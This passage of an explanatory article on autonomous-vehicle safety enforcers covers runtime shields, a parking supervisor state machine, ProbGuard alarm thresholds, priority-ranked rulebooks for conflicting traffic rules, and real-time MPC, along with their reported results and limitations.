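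Adding a rule to speed up solved this problem, but with that rule the enforcer changed 40% of the decisions of a network that had never crashed on this road. Designers of shields aimed for minimum interference, which this enforcer no longer achieves.

Changing lane requires more information than slowing down. On the three-lane road, the enforcer moves the car to the right whenever the next lane is free, even if the car is too close to the vehicle ahead and would otherwise slow down. It treats the lane as free if no vehicle is ahead in it, and receives no data about vehicles behind, so a real car following this rule could cut in front of faster traffic.

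Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, also correct a neural network, which in their case parks a car in a simulated car park. Their supervisor is a state machine with six states that runs ten times a second:

| State | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Passes on the network's commands |
| Too fast | Cuts the throttle at 7.5 km/h |
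| Stalled | Applies some throttle for one second |
| At the target | Brakes and holds the car still for about two seconds |
| At the edge of the car park | Brakes for 0.4 seconds |
| Recovery | Reverses for 2.5 seconds, steering towards the parking space |

With the supervisor, successful attempts rose from 327 to 375 out of 384. Collisions fell from 11 to 4, and attempts that ran out of time fell from 29 to 3. More than half of the improvement came from getting the car to finish parking in time. Similarly, REDriver's largest gains came from making Apollo drive on.

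Gao and colleagues chose the supervisor's 16 settings by hand after studying failures in the same car park, some at spaces they later used in the test. One setting is the position of the car park's edge on the simulator's map. The result shows that a small state machine can correct known faults in a known place. They state that the supervisor offers no formal safety guarantee and that they haven't tested it elsewhere.

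If the car drove well past its space, the supervisor kept it inside the car park but still couldn't stop it from parking in the wrong space. In other attempts, the supervisor and the network issued conflicting commands, and the car alternated between throttle and brake until time ran out. On a real car, the "stalled" state would also need information about obstacles. It depends on the car's speed and the network's commands, so it could push the car forward when somebody was standing in the way.

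### Acting earlier and more gently

A mild response takes longer to work, so the enforcer has to start it earlier. In one of Wang and Wei's driving tests for ProbGuard, the rule requires a car close to a red light to stop within 0.2 seconds. A car braking at 6 m/s² can do this only if it is moving at about 4 km/h or less, so an enforcer that waits until the rule applies will nearly always be too late.

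ProbGuard can act earlier because it estimates the probability of a violation in advance. An engineer could use that estimate to set a different response for each level of risk.

In a test scenario with a difficult left turn, Wang and Wei estimated that a slow-moving car had a 47% risk of collision with no priority vehicle ahead and a 57% risk with one, so its probability of staying safe was 53% or 43%. An alarm that sounds when this probability is below 0.5 separates the two situations, while a threshold of 0.3 raises an alarm in neither and 0.7 raises one in both. A car could slow down when the probability is below 0.5 and stop only when it is below 0.3. However, the 0.5 threshold produced frequent false alarms, which would be irritating if the car slowed down each time and dangerous if it stopped.

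Wang and Wei compared stopping with a milder response for simulated household robots, but they haven't tested such a scheme on the road. A language model controlled each robot, and at each alarm ProbGuard either halted the robot or warned the model and let it choose another action.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
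| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at the strictest threshold was the safest option, but the robots then completed only about one task in ten. They completed nearly the same number of tasks with the warning as with the most lenient halting rule, and the warning led to half as many unsafe outcomes. So the warning was safer than halting when the robots had to get a reasonable amount of work done.

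The comparison probably understates the disadvantage of halting a car, since a household robot is usually safe when it stands still. But the comparison also depends on a controller that can interpret a warning and has time to change its plan. A conventional planner would need a different correction, such as a lower speed limit.

### Letting a minor rule yield to a serious one

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a scooter rider fell in front of a driverless Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid hitting the rider.

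Two separate stop policies can't express this preference. Suppose one automaton forbids collisions, another forbids crossing a solid line, and an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop. The first automaton enters *Violation* if the car stays in its lane, and the second does if it swerves. Either violation triggers the same brake command, and neither automaton encodes that the collision is worse.

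In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, then at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, add the missing information in two steps. First, for each rule, they score every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. Briefly driving at 47 km/h in a 45 km/h zone then counts for much less than driving at 80 km/h for a minute.

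Second, a rulebook ranks the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. In the example with the obstacle, the comparison is simple:

| Outcome | Collision (higher priority) | Crossing the line (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane and brake | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve across the line | 0 | 1 |

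Swerving is better because it does better on the higher-ranked rule. If the other lane contained an oncoming car, swerving would also cause a collision, and the better choice would depend on how bad each collision was. Stopping is still an option, and when the car has room to stop without breaking any rule, stopping scores 0 on both rules and beats either of these outcomes.

A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, such as keeping clear of a parked car and staying in the lane, and the manufacturer may then choose which comes first. In a test with a real Renault Zoe, Censi and colleagues showed that reversing the order of these two rules changed the planned path. When clearance ranked first, the car planned to cross the lane boundary to leave more space.

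Choosing a ranking can be a moral decision. In another test, the software registered two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s. Its braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, the car planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions that were its fault ranked higher, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the other vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set such priorities.

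The braking limit made this dilemma much worse than necessary. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, it would have slowed to about 1 m/s by the time it reached the vehicle in its lane. Harder braking can prevent some conflicts between rules, but it won't resolve all of them.

A ranking can also permit a violation that better planning would have avoided. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a planner may obey every rule within the few seconds it looks ahead and still reach a point where it has to break one. The rulebook then selects the least serious violation, even though an earlier planning mistake made it necessary.

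Engineers could instead write exceptions into the automata, such as "do not cross the line unless this prevents a collision". Manas and colleagues describe a system that adds layers of exceptions to each traffic rule, so that a monitor can recognise when a violation is justified. This works well for a few rules, but with many rules it is easier to put them in order than to write an exception for every pair that might conflict. nuTonomy used about 15 rules, which form 105 pairs. It expected to need about 200 rules for complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore, which would form 19,900 pairs.

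### The price of more choices

The red-light enforcer needs the light's colour, the distance to the line and the stopping distance. The cruise control enforcer also needs a model of how two cars move. A rulebook needs a prediction of each possible action's outcome, including how other road users will respond. Each added model or prediction can be wrong, and an enforcer that can steer or accelerate may then cause a collision.

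The number of states also grows with each added rule. In Su and colleagues' method, an "until" rule produces an automaton with four states. Enforcing two such rules together takes 4 × 4 = 16 states, and ten would take more than a million. Enforcers that only brake avoid this because they can run side by side without conflict. With other responses, someone has to work out what happens when two rules call for different actions.

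It is also harder to tell what a proof about these enforcers establishes. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their enforcer slows the car when the gap is too small, speeds it up when the gap is large, and otherwise accepts the network's command. The proof shows that the enforcer follows these rules, but not that the rules prevent collisions. The method in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* applies only to certain restricted types of hybrid automata, because computers can't answer the necessary questions for the other types.

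Applying rulebooks in real time poses a further problem for controllers. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine kinds of rule into four levels: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Ten times a second, their controller plans the next three seconds by minimising a total penalty in which violations at higher levels count far more heavily.

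A sum of penalties doesn't preserve the ranking exactly. The penalty grows with the square of the violation, so small violations get small penalties even at the top level. Suppose the penalty for a safety violation is 100 times the penalty for a regulatory violation of the same size. A safety violation of 0.1 then has a penalty of 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as a regulatory violation of 1. The controller would accept that safety violation to avoid a regulatory violation larger than 1. A strict ranking would prevent this, but the controller would have to solve several optimisation problems in each cycle instead of one.

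Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules almost exactly as often, on average, as the human drivers in the recordings. It did worse on some individual rules, such as speed limits, where its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower.

The calculation usually took 28 milliseconds, but the longest took 104, slightly over the 100 available. If the controller hasn't finished after 90 milliseconds, it uses the best plan it has found so far. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the controller as a prototype that is neither formally safe nor guaranteed to meet its deadlines. It records how far each plan breaks each rule, so engineers can check afterwards which rule was broken.
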